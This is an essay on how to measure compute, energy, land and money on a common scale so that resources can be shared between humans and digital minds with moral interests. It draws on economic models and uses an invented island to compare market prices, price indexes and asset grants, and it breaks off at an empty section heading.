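# Measuring Compute, Energy, Matter and Time on One Scale for Humans and Digital Minds

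## Why sharing with digital minds needs a common measure

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It might be an emulation of one person's brain or an artificial intelligence with a quite different design. Philosophers disagree about whether such minds could be conscious and whether any already exist. The question of how to share resources with them arises once we assume that some digital minds have interests that count morally for their own sake, as human interests do. Humans and digital minds will then sometimes want the same river, power station or public money, and somebody will have to decide how much each gets.

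In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that, once the technology is mature, a given quantity of resources could produce far more welfare in digital minds than in biological humans, which could make it hard to decide how to divide resources between them. One policy they consider gives 99.99% of resources to these highly efficient digital minds and 0.01% to humans. They think it could do well by both sides' standards because the total would be so large. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) add that one could make a case for leaving existing humanity in control of a significant fraction, such as 10%, of accessible natural resources and wealth.

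Each of these percentages needs a total. Adding wheat fields, rivers, memory chips and power stations into one total requires a common measure, a single scale on which different resources can be added up and compared between minds. This need is easy to overlook among humans, because people live on broadly the same things and a sum of money goes about as far for one neighbour as for the next. A human and a digital mind have almost no needs in common. A digital mind needs processor time, which can't feed a human, and it has no use for a field of potatoes. Both can use electricity, but it can't replace food for a human.

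### What each kind of mind lives on

Humans need food, the land and water to produce it, and somewhere to live. People usually measure food energy in kilocalories and electricity in watts, but converting between them is easy. A watt is one joule of energy per second, and a diet of 1,000 kilocalories a day is about 48 watts.

*Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* puts an adult brain's energy use at about 415 kilocalories a day (20 watts), or 23% of the whole body's. The body therefore uses about 1,800 kilocalories a day, or 87 watts. Farms have to supply more than this. *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, puts the world's food supply in 2023 at more than 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, or about 145 watts, and some of that food is never eaten.

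The land needed to feed a person depends mostly on diet. The world had 0.19 hectares of cropland per person in 2023, according to FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025). Including pasture, farmland comes to 4.8 billion hectares, or roughly 0.6 hectares per person. Farming also takes 72% of the fresh water that people use, according to an FAO report covered in Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable*. *Carrying Capacity of U.S. agricultural land* (Picardy, Wilkins and colleagues, 2016) modelled ten diets for the United States and found that feeding one person for a year took from 0.13 to 1.08 hectares, an eightfold range. Our World in Data's *If the world adopted a plant-based diet* (2021) estimates that farmland would fall from about 4 billion hectares to 1 billion if everyone stopped eating animal products. So even for humans, a "basic" ration of land has no fixed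 size until someone decides how much meat it should allow for.

A digital mind needs chips to compute on, memory to hold its state, electricity, and a way to remove the heat that the electricity produces. The closest present-day guide to these needs is the AI accelerator, a chip specialised for AI arithmetic. In a June 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, assumes 1,800 watts for one of its current Rubin chips. Earlier that year, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gave an unofficial figure of 2,300 watts. Each Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, and the racks that hold the chips are cooled entirely by liquid.

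The power attributed to each chip rises as more of the supporting equipment is counted. NVIDIA lists 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including its share of the facility's power. In NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for data centers, a rack of 64 such chips draws about 225 kilowatts, or 3.5 kilowatts per chip. Anyone who wants to ration power to digital minds would first have to decide whether the ration includes the pumps and network switches.

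On the lowest of these figures, one accelerator draws as much power as about twenty human bodies or ninety human brains. How much power a digital mind would use is uncertain, because nobody knows how many accelerators one mind would need, or how many minds could share an accelerator.

### The case that digital lives will be cheap

Shulman and Bostrom think running a digital mind will likely become much cheaper than keeping a human brain and body alive, because hardware has been getting cheaper for decades. They expect the gap to be wider above bare subsistence, since people want expensive physical things such as houses and transport, whereas a digital mind could meet the equivalent wants with virtual goods. It also need not suffer from bad weather, pollution, disease or old age. A year of good life would therefore cost far less for a humanlike digital mind than for a human, and a resource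 that helps one human a little might help many digital minds a great deal.

They write that if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds in a situation of scarcity. Ten minds for twelve months is 120 mind-months, so each digital mind would use 1/120 of the energy a human uses.

If "a human's energy" means the 145 watts of food in the FAO's figures, the supposition gives each digital mind 1.2 watts, and a single 1,800-watt Rubin chip would have to run about 1,500 minds at once. If it means everything a person uses, including heating and transport, the allowance rises in proportion. Shulman and Bostrom are writing about future hardware, so the limits of present chips do not refute their argument. But the argument has force only once hardware achieves that ratio, and the ratio depends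 on what is counted as the human's energy.

In their other example, governments might respond to mass unemployment caused by AI with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, funded by taxes. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans do, and their numbers can grow quickly because software is easy to copy, the budget would have to be split among more and more recipients. An equal payment would then fall below what a human needs to survive, while still being enough for a digital mind.

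An unequal stipend may not save the humans. If the state pays out so as to confer equal benefits for the money, the payments go to whoever turns them into the most life. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, money that would keep a human alive for one day goes instead to a digital mind, which can live on it for a year. They see two ways to avoid this, probably in combination, though both are uncomfortable: favouring humans over digital minds with equal moral status and greater need, or restricting how fast digital minds may reproduce. Bostrom and Shulman later repeat that a basic income would require rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run".

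These two examples use different scales. The month-for-a-year comparison counts energy, and in it a human life uses 120 times as much as a digital one. The stipend counts money, and a year for a day is a ratio of 365. Both figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that low energy use and low monetary cost are separate properties. A mind that uses little electricity but a lot of memory could still be expensive in a year when memory is short. TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge* describes such a shortage, driven by AI's own demand.

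Whether a stipend is equal depends on how it is measured. If everyone receives the same number of dollars, humans are the first to fall below what they need for a basic life. If everyone instead receives the same fraction of what they need for a basic life, humans and digital minds fall short together and by the same proportion, however many recipients there are. Shulman and Bostrom's warning about the equal stipend is therefore partly a warning about measuring equality in money, and it leaves open whether another scale would work better.

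### Rates, amounts and operations

Three distinctions matter for any such scale, and people who argue about AI and electricity often run them together.

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A chip that draws 1,800 watts (1.8 kilowatts) uses 43 kilowatt-hours of energy in a day, as much as the world's food supply provides for about twelve people in the same day. An entitlement to power and an entitlement to energy can allow the same total use over a year but work differently in practice. A digital mind with a right to 2 kilowatts can use up to 17,520 kilowatt-hours in a year, but can never draw more than 2 kilowatts at once. If it had a right to 17,520 kilowatt-hours a year instead, it could, with enough hardware, use all of that energy in January by drawing 24 kilowatts, whereas a human gains nothing from eating a year's food in a month.

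Power is an example of a flow, which arrives at so much per unit of time, and energy is an example of a stock, which someone can keep and spend later. The river that feeds a dam is a flow, the water behind the dam is a stock, and the operator decides how fast to turn one into the other. Some resources combine the two. A field is still there after the harvest, but the harvest comes once a year. A chip lasts for years, but any hour it stands idle is lost. Saying that one mind "has" a hectare and another "has" a chip compares two stocks, but each mind stays alive on the flow its stock yields.

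Compute, or processing capacity, lacks a consistent unit. People count it in operations per second or, for a finished job, in total operations. An operation is one elementary step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and its size depends on how many bits those numbers occupy. NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip at up to 50 quadrillion operations per second on four-bit numbers and 33 trillion on sixty-four-bit numbers. The measured compute of the same chip, using the same electricity, can therefore differ by a factor of about 1,500.

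Counting operations also misses most of the energy used. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures from the computer architect William Dally and colleagues showing that adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. A mind that moves a lot of data could therefore use far more energy than one that does the same number of additions but moves less data.

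For brains, even the definition of an operation is unsettled. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* estimates that the human brain performs at least 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, by one definition, on about 15 watts, but warns against taking the analogy with computers literally. By that figure, a brain matches two Rubin chips if the chips' operations are counted in four-bit numbers, and about 3,000 if they are counted in sixty-four-bit numbers. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* raises the possibility that it is a mistake to measure nervous systems in operations per second at all. Anyone writing a rule that promises every mind "equal compute" would first have to decide whether to count a brain's operations and how to compare them with a chip's.

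### Four tests for a measure

A usable common measure should at least cover what is scarce. If minds are competing for memory and the measure counts only electricity, one party can take all the memory and still appear to hold an equal share. What is scarce also differs from place to place. Water may be plentiful in one valley and scarce enough in the next to determine who survives, so a measure that fixes its list of resources in advance may leave out something scarce.

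The measure should also stay meaningful over time, so that an allotment written down this year still makes sense in thirty years, when diets have changed and computers do more with each watt. What this requires is open to argument, because a kilowatt will be the same physical quantity in 2056 but what a mind can do with it will have changed, and either may matter.

Sharing must also resist manipulation, so nobody should be able to enlarge a share by relabelling what they hold or redesigning the claimants. Relabelling is easy when the unit is not precisely defined. An owner of chips can make them look slow by reporting their speed in 64-bit operations, then make the same chips look fast to buyers by using 4-bit operations. Redesign is mostly a digital problem, because human needs are roughly fixed, whereas a developer chooses, within limits, what a new digital mind will need. If shares go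 by need, a firm could build minds that need twice as much power and collect twice as much on their behalf. If shares go by head, it could split one large mind into several small ones and claim a share for each.

A measure should not favour one kind of mind by construction, but this is the hardest requirement to state exactly. Bostrom and Shulman propose a Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, which holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. They add that equal status does not require treating two beings alike in every respect, since their interests may differ. The principle therefore does not require a measure to give humans and digital minds the same quantity of anything. If the principle is extended from moral status to measurement, it would rule out a scale on which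 one kind of mind comes out worse regardless of the facts.

Shulman and Bostrom test a proposed rule for digital minds by asking whether we could endorse it for non-digital minds in analogous circumstances. Suppose a measure that counts only land were applied to families who live on boats. It would class them as destitute no matter how many fish they caught, and few people would accept it as a basis for deciding what the families are owed. Counting only land would make digital minds look poor in the same way. Counting only grid electricity would instead make humans look poor, because the sunlight that grows their food is never metered. A fair complaint against either measure is that its author knew which group it would favor before looking at any cases.

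### An island with two hundred inhabitants

An invented island makes the problem small enough to check by hand. It has 100 hectares of usable land and a dam that supplies a steady 300 kilowatts. One hundred humans and one hundred digital minds live there. Rain is plentiful, every digital mind already has its chips and memory, and all of them run at human speed, so a year is equally long for everyone. Only land and electricity have to be shared.

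A standard life is the bundle of resources that keeps one mind at a basic standard. A human on the island needs half a hectare of land for food and a house, plus 1 kilowatt of electricity. A digital mind needs 2 kilowatts and no land. These numbers are assumptions, but two are close to real figures. Half a hectare is a little under the world's farmland per person, and 2 kilowatts is about what one current AI accelerator draws.

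| | Number | Land per standard life | Electricity per standard life | Needed for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 0.5 ha | 1 kW | 50 ha and 100 kW |
| Digital minds | 100 | none | 2 kW | 200 kW |
| The island's supply | | | | 100 ha and 300 kW |

For now, nobody may cover land with solar panels. Without that rule, the inhabitants could generate electricity on spare fields, so land and electricity would no longer be fully separate resources.

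One hundred human lives take 100 kilowatts, one hundred digital lives take 200, and the dam supplies 300. Everyone can have exactly one standard life, with 50 hectares but no power left over.

Dividing each resource equally is itself a choice, even though it is the obvious way to avoid choosing a measure. It is a poor choice here unless the inhabitants can trade afterwards, because it ignores what each resource is worth to whom. Each of the two hundred inhabitants would receive half a hectare and 1.5 kilowatts. The humans would have all they need and half a kilowatt to spare. The digital minds would have land they have no use for and only three quarters of the power they need to live at the basic standard. Half the population would fall below that standard, although the island could keep everyone at it.

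In the earlier arrangement, where everyone has one standard life, the shares are equal when counted in standard lives. But each digital mind has twice as many kilowatts as a human, and humans hold all the land. If we put land and electricity on one scale, a human's bundle equals a digital mind's only when half a hectare counts for exactly 1 kilowatt. Humans have more if land counts for more than that, and digital minds have more if it counts for less.

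How the islanders measure shares has practical consequences. The dam has no spare electricity, so the digital minds will fall below a basic life if an official decides that they have too much electricity and evens it out. The same will happen to the humans if an official decides that their land makes them rich and takes electricity from them in compensation. The 50 spare hectares could go to anyone, but half the inhabitants cannot use them. What would count as an equal share of this island under a market price, a count of energy, a comparison of whole bundles, or a refusal to trade certain things at all?

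## Letting market prices set the exchange rate

Market prices already put different goods on one scale. If a year's use of a hectare costs as much as 400 kilowatts of power for a year, then someone with the land and someone with the power have equal shares by market value, even if neither could live on what the other has. A rule for sharing resources between humans and digital minds could use this scale. Everyone would start with the same income and trade freely, and the size of a share would be its market price.

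### What prices have in their favour

The facts needed to share resources well are scattered among those who use them. On the island, a farmer knows which field floods in spring, and a digital mind knows whether it can pause for an hour without losing anything it cares about. An official rationing land and electricity would have to collect thousands of such facts, and many would be out of date before the ration took effect. In a market, buyers and sellers act on what they know, and their bids move the price. When the dam runs low, electricity becomes more expensive, and the users who can most easily wait stop buying. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this argument about human economies in the 1940s.

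Prices also measure how much a buyer takes from others. On an island with no spare electricity, anyone who uses a kilowatt takes it from someone else, and in a competitive market the price is about what the next buyer would have paid for it. Two minds that spend equal incomes therefore take equal value from everyone else.

This definition of an equal share does not require anyone to know how much a kilowatt benefits a human compared with a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so comparing strengths between agents requires a further assumption about how to put them on a common scale. Setting the exchange rate by market prices does not require that assumption, because each buyer compares only its own options.

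Trade also fixes the worst fault of dividing each resource equally, which left the digital minds with land they couldn't use and the humans with spare power. Both sides would gain from swapping land for power.

### How solar panels tie land to power

Suppose the island now allows solar panels, and a covered hectare yields 400 kilowatts, averaged over day and night. This assumes that sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, and that the panels cover the ground completely and turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. Real solar farms produce less per hectare because they leave gaps between the rows. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the panels are free.

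Free trade then sets the exchange rate between land and electricity. If a hectare rents for 300 kilowatts, anyone can rent it, cover it with panels, sell 400 kilowatts and keep 100, so people bid the rent up to 400. If it rents for 500, landowners with panels earn more by removing them and renting the land to farmers, and the extra farmland brings the rent down to 400. The rate holds as long as some land is used for crops and some for panels. If the panels needed upkeep worth 50 kilowatts per hectare, the rent would settle at 350.

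At a rate of 400 kilowatts per hectare, the half hectare that feeds and houses a human is worth 200 kilowatts, enough for 100 digital standard lives. Adding the kilowatt of electricity each human also uses, a human standard life takes resources worth 201 kilowatts, while a digital one takes 2. Giving every inhabitant one standard life now looks very unequal, because each human holds about a hundred times as much by market value as each digital mind. The 50 spare hectares, which no digital mind could use before, could power another 10,000 digital minds.

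The land is worth 40,000 kilowatts and the dam supplies 300, so if all two hundred inhabitants have the same income, each can spend the equivalent of 201.5 kilowatts. A human who spends this on land and electricity in the basic proportions gets about 1.0 standard life, while a digital mind gets about 100.8.

Whether that result is fair depends on what the equality is for. If the aim is that nobody takes more from the common stock than anyone else, market prices achieve this. A human life on this island occupies land that could power a hundred digital lives, and a measure that left this out would mislead the people deciding how to use the land. If the aim is that everyone lives about equally well, market prices fall short by a factor of about 100, although nobody can say how much a digital mind gains from its hundredth standard life.

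### Who owns the land

A market does not produce equal incomes by itself. It weights people's preferences by how much they can pay, which depends on what they already own. The table shows the island under three patterns of ownership, with each group dividing its property equally among its members.

| Who owns what | Income per human | Standard lives per human | Income per digital mind | Standard lives per digital mind |
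|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has an equal share | 201.5 kW | 1.0 | 201.5 kW | 100.8 |
| Humans own the land, digital minds own the dam | 400 kW | 2.0 | 3 kW | 1.5 |
| Digital minds own the land, humans own the dam | 3 kW | 0.015 | 400 kW | 200 |

The exchange rate is 400 kilowatts per hectare in every row, because the panels fix it. Ownership decides who can afford to live. In the last row the humans starve at the same prices that let everyone prosper in the second. (Where nobody can convert land, ownership can change the prices too.)

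People who favour prices as a measure can reply that this objection is to the starting point, which a government can change without abandoning prices. Land is convenient to tax for this purpose because a tax does not reduce the amount of land. In *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz expect the gains from technology to flow in the long run to the owners of whatever cannot be reproduced, and argue that a state can tax and redistribute those gains "without creating distortions". On the island, a tax that took all the rent from land and paid it out equally would give everyone 200 kilowatts, almost all of an equal income, no matter who owned the land.

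### When machines and people bid for the same inputs

Economists have modeled what happens when machines compete with people for scarce inputs. They were mostly studying wages and growth, and did not need to assume that the machines matter morally. Their results are relevant to sharing resources because they identify the conditions under which humans can still afford what a human life requires.

"Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek says in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. In slides from January 2018, Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats both as entities that absorb resources, supply labour and multiply when they absorb more than they need for upkeep. Both depend on something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. In the simplest version, output is

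Y = T<sup>α</sup>(A<sub>h</sub>L<sub>h</sub> + A<sub>m</sub>L<sub>m</sub>)<sup>1−α</sup>

where T is the fixed input, L<sub>h</sub> and L<sub>m</sub> are the amounts of human and machine labour, and A<sub>h</sub> and A<sub>m</sub> are their productivities. The exponent α says how much output depends on the fixed input. Because extra workers have to share the same land, each one adds less than the average. Starting from an economy without machines, a machine therefore pays for its own upkeep only if its output per unit of upkeep exceeds a human's by a factor of 1/(1−α). If α is one third, the machine has to be one and a half times as productive for what it consumes.

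Below that threshold, machines use more than they add, so each one reduces the number of humans. Above it, machines can support a larger human population than could live without them, provided that humans collect all the rent from the fixed input. The machines then earn exactly their upkeep, and Korinek describes them as "emancipated but broke". If machines own the fixed input instead, the economy can run entirely for their benefit. Korinek rejects the idea that it would need human customers. The cases between these extremes differ in how the fixed input is divided between humans and machines.

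Korinek then lets machine productivity grow indefinitely in a more general model with many goods. Human wages and the human population fall toward zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- Machines have no property rights, so humans keep all the rent.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed inputs that human goods require.
- Machines cannot do without some good that only human labour can produce.

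Solar panels undermine the second condition. While the island banned them, digital minds had no use for farmland, although both groups wanted power from the dam. Once fields can hold panels, growing potatoes has to earn at least as much as generating electricity on the same land. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), a later set of slides, identifies the scarcity of inputs that nobody can reproduce as the mechanism that endangers humanity. Its policy options include a regular subsistence income for humans and property rights restricted to them.

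*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives an exchange rate between human work and compute, much as panels gave one between land and power. The paper assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute will grow without limit. Computers then take over all the work that growth depends on. If they do some of every job, output becomes Y = A(Q + H), where Q is the compute available, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Each worker earns the value of the compute that would replace them.

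Wages therefore stay positive but stop growing, while income from compute keeps rising. Labour's share of all income is H/(Q + H), which shrinks toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for a brain and 10<sup>54</sup> for the computing capacity the economy might eventually reach. At those figures, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total.

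Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than before the transition. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much to work elsewhere. But this argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce too, the people in the zone have to outbid everyone else for it. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and land rents combined would still rise. Tenants, however, would pay the higher rents and receive none of them.

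In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), fixed inputs such as minerals can hold back growth, leading to stagnation and a collapse in wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar view of the long run, when technological progress slows and land and energy become the main constraints. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) disputes Restrepo's assumption that computers will control machines capable of any physical work. If some essential physical task can never be automated, and cognitive and physical work each earn a fixed share of income, human labour keeps a constant share of a growing total. Korinek's third condition has the same form, and both arguments depend on whether such a task exists.

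Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* offers a more hopeful argument from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade if each specialises in what it does relatively well. Unless robots are better than people at everything in the same proportion, people have something to sell, and in the simplest models their wages rise, though Forethought allows that wages could also fall to zero. Comparative advantage implies that a human gains something from trading, but not that the gain is enough to live on. *four scenarios of job reducing ai* makes this point by requiring a worker to consume a certain number of calories and take up a certain amount of space. If new uses drive up the price of land and energy faster than the worker's earnings rise, the worker can gain from every trade and still go hungry.

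*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson, presents a growth model with no separate limit on land or energy. In the model, intelligent machines can replace human workers once computers are cheap enough. Investors then build machine workers until a worker earns no more than a computer of the same cost, so wages fall along with computer prices. If computer prices halve every two years and the other quantities are given cautious values, the economy grows by 45% a year instead of 4.3%. Human wages may drop below what a human needs to survive, but a human who keeps a fixed fraction of all capital gets rapidly richer. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan summarises Hanson's outlook as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", meaning plenty for humans, who own land and capital, and bare subsistence for machines living on wages.

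Korinek and Hanson make different assumptions about scarcity, but agree that humans who live only on wages are in danger and humans who own productive property can do well. A market price is therefore a much safer measure for humans who start with a share of the land than for those who have to buy one.

### A price index for each kind of mind

Equal incomes still leave each digital mind with a hundred times as many standard lives as a human. Economists face a milder version of this problem when they compare incomes between countries, and they handle it with a price index, the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Humans and digital minds have such different needs that each would require its own basket. On the island, the human index is 201 kilowatts and the digital index is 2 kilowatts.

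The two can also diverge over time. Korinek suggests that the digital basket is already getting cheaper faster than the human one, because producing what humans consume takes more human labour. If everyone's money income stays the same for a year while the price of the digital basket falls by 20% and the price of the human basket doesn't change, digital minds end up 25% better off in real terms and humans no better off. A single inflation rate for the whole economy would be wrong for both groups.

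Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, divides American spending in a way that gives a rough idea of the two baskets' relative size. In 2018, human consumption was $13.9 trillion and investment, which Korinek counts as what machines absorb, was $3.6 trillion. Korinek thinks the investment figure severely understates what machines absorb, because firms record most spending on AI as an ordinary business expense.

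A government could use the two indexes to set incomes that give every islander the same number of standard lives. It would divide 40,300 kilowatts by the 20,300 needed to give everyone one standard life. Everyone would then have 1.99 standard lives, with an income of about 399 kilowatts for a human and 4 for a digital mind. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* defends unequal payments of this kind. Many welfare states pay disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people consider this unfair discrimination, so paying humans more because they need more would probably be permissible too. Unequal payments would also address the worry that an equal stipend could fall below human subsistence.

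The same post notes that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive than humans. If digital minds turn out to be more expensive, payments according to need would favour them instead.

But somebody has to choose the baskets, and the human index depends heavily on the choice of diet. *Carrying Capacity of U.S. agricultural land* compared ten diets, which needed between 0.13 and 1.08 hectares per person. With land at 400 kilowatts per hectare, plus the kilowatt of electricity, the human index could range from 53 to 433 kilowatts. An income of 201.5 kilowatts would buy nearly four basic lives on the diet that needs the least land, and less than half of one on the diet that needs the most.

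Indexed incomes also reward firms for designing minds that need more energy. Suppose a firm adds 100 digital minds to the island that need 200 kilowatts each instead of 2. One standard life for everyone now takes 40,300 kilowatts, which is all the island has, so everyone else drops from 1.99 standard lives to 1. Under equal money incomes, the firm would have gained nothing by making its minds need more energy, because each newcomer would have received the same income whatever it needed. An indexed system would have to limit the needs it covers or charge the designer for the excess.

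### What copying does to an equal income

Equal money incomes also have a weakness, because each income depends on the number of inhabitants. If the 100 digital minds each make one copy, 300 inhabitants share the same 40,300 kilowatts and each receives about 134. A digital mind can still buy 67 standard lives with that, but a human can buy only 0.67.

An equal income covers the humans' basic life with only half a kilowatt to spare, so the first copy pushes them below the basic standard. Yet the island could support 10,100 digital minds at that standard after providing for all 100 humans. The humans go short because each new copy receives a hundred times what it needs, and panels take up a larger share of the island to supply it.

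Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, explains why copying could be fast even if most digital minds had no wish to copy themselves. An upload is a computer model of a particular person's brain. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether she has copies for company. If someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. An investor can lend the copy the price of its hardware and be repaid from its wages. The copy needs no childhood or training. A few lawyers who reason this way are enough to bring the wage for contract law down to about the lowest that any of them will accept, and the same can happen in other trades.

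Hanson argues that almost everyone could still gain, since total wealth rises and people who own diversified assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, would earn more than they lose in wages. For those who lose out, Hanson prefers taxing uploads and copies to forbidding them, but concedes in a note that, when wealth is counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

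In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) finds that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Shiller identifies digital minds by observable traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence, so the estimate doesn't measure how many would have morally relevant interests. Digital minds would also be hard to count, because people could disagree about what counts as one. For example, one AI model on one cluster of chips might provide a hundred people with a virtual friend each. Shiller counts the friends, but someone else might count the model or the cluster. If every mind received the same income, counting the friends would make the total payment a hundred times larger than counting the model or the cluster.

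Shulman and Bostrom consider how human societies would react if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. They expect the law would limit reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to cover the child's needs, or by issuing a limited number of permits. For elections, they suggest that someone who makes duplicates might have to share their voting power with those duplicates.

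The same rule could apply to income. If the island's digital minds have to split their 201.5 kilowatts with their copies, each can make 99 copies before the group falls to the basic standard. The island would then hold 10,000 digital minds with just over one standard life each, which nearly fills it without taking anything from the humans. This arrangement disadvantages the copies, who have no claim of their own and depend on what their originals happened to own. Many societies accept something similar for children's inheritances, but they also give every child a claim on public support, which the island's copies would lack.

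### The memory shortage of 2026

Prices can change faster than people can adjust to them, as the market for computer memory shows. AI companies, a new class of buyer, compete with phone makers for the same chips, as digital minds would compete with farmers for land, though no digital minds with moral claims are bidding for the chips.

Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports the December forecast of IDC, a market-research firm. AI orders and supply agreements have taken up about half of the world's available capacity to make working memory and storage chips. IDC expects smartphones to cost 28.7% more on average in 2026 than they did in 2025. For 2027 it forecasts an average of $682, which is 16.5% above the 2026 figure and about 50% above the 2025 one. It expects sales of 953 million phones in 2027, a quarter fewer than in 2025.

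The losses are concentrated among cheap phones. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Subtracting sub-$200 phones from total sales leaves slightly more phones above $200 in 2027 than in 2025, though some of them will be cheap models whose prices have risen above $200. Memory still went to the buyers willing to pay most, as it should in a market, and the people with the smallest budgets dropped out.

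GeekRadar also points out that the average price rises when cheap phones disappear, even if no phone's price goes up. This effect could account for more than half of the forecast increase. If phones under $200 cost $150 on average in 2025, and neither that average nor the average for more expensive phones had changed, the shift toward more expensive phones would still have raised the overall average by about 27%. A stipend linked to the average phone price would therefore change with the mix of phones sold. It would instead need to follow the price of the basic phone the recipient needs, but that phone may no longer be for sale.

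Forecasts do not solve the problem of timing. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) gave IDC's August forecast for the year. By December, IDC had reduced the expected drop for 2026 to 14% but cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones. It expects no relief from the memory shortage before the second half of 2028, partly because new factories will probably serve AI and servers first. High prices encourage companies to produce more memory, but someone who needs a phone this winter can't wait for it, and nobody can produce more land.

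Something similar would happen on the island if better panels doubled the yield to 800 kilowatts per hectare. Land would double in price, and a human standard life would cost 401 kilowatts. A stipend fixed at 201.5 kilowatts would cover only about half of that. If the government reset the stipend to an equal share of the island's new total, it would be 401.5 kilowatts, enough to keep humans at the basic standard, but the government would have to do this before anyone ran out of food.

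### Giving money or giving assets

One way to protect people from changing prices is to give them resources directly. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals for sharing wealth among human citizens if AI takes most of their jobs. A universal basic income pays cash, while universal basic services provide necessities such as food and housing. Universal basic capital gives people assets, such as company shares, so they can live on the returns. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the assets and pays out the dividends.

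On the island, the cash and asset grants start out equal in value. Half a hectare plus 1.5 kilowatts from the dam is worth 201.5 kilowatts, the same as the equal cash income. When the 100 copies arrive, a cash income divided equally among all inhabitants falls to 134 kilowatts, but a human who owns half a hectare can still feed herself from it. She can also do so if better panels double the price of land. Her security leaves less for the copies, because the land already has owners when they arrive.

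Trammell and Ho ask why the state should give people capital when they could buy it with their cash. The island's humans would find this difficult because they could hardly save anything. Suppose land sells for twenty years' rent and savings earn 5% a year. A human living at the basic standard can save half a kilowatt's worth of income each year and would need about 120 years to buy her half hectare. A digital mind living at its own basic standard can save 199.5 kilowatts' worth and would need about 14 years. Equal incomes could therefore lead to very unequal ownership within a generation, even if nobody cheated and everyone was equally thrifty. Korinek's later slides list greater patience and higher productivity as reasons why machines might accumulate resources, but low living costs would be enough.

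Trammell and Ho give three general reasons for transfers in kind. First, people may save too little or invest badly, perhaps because they are used to a world in which they could always work. Second, concentrated ownership can harm everyone else by giving the rich too much political power. Third, the state can provide some things, such as public transport, more cheaply in bulk. On the island, the gap in saving makes the second reason especially strong. The third applies to the dam, which would be hard to run in two hundred separate pieces.

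The freedom to spend as one likes counts against all this, and Trammell and Ho think it needs little defence. It matters more when recipients differ as much as humans and digital minds do. If a state gave everyone food and housing, digital minds could not use them, though they could at least resell land or shares.

Some versions of universal basic capital would restrict the sale of assets, so that nobody could sell their livelihood in a bad year. That rule might save the life of a human with half a hectare. But it would also make it harder for a digital mind to sell a field, which it can't use until someone installs solar panels there, and so would remove one of the main advantages of having a market.

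The most extreme option that Trammell and Ho describe is to give citizens equipment with a switch to shut it down or destroy it, so they keep some power over an economy that no longer needs their work. They offer this as an illustration and warn of immense risks. If the equipment were running a digital mind, the owner of the switch would also have the power to kill that mind.

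## Counting energy or free energy

Better solar panels can double the price of a human life on the island without changing what a human eats. A kilowatt-hour stays the same size whatever happens to panels, rents or the number of digital minds, so some people have proposed energy as the common measure. They would add up the energy in everything a mind uses and say that two minds have equal shares if their totals match.

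### Why energy looks like the right unit

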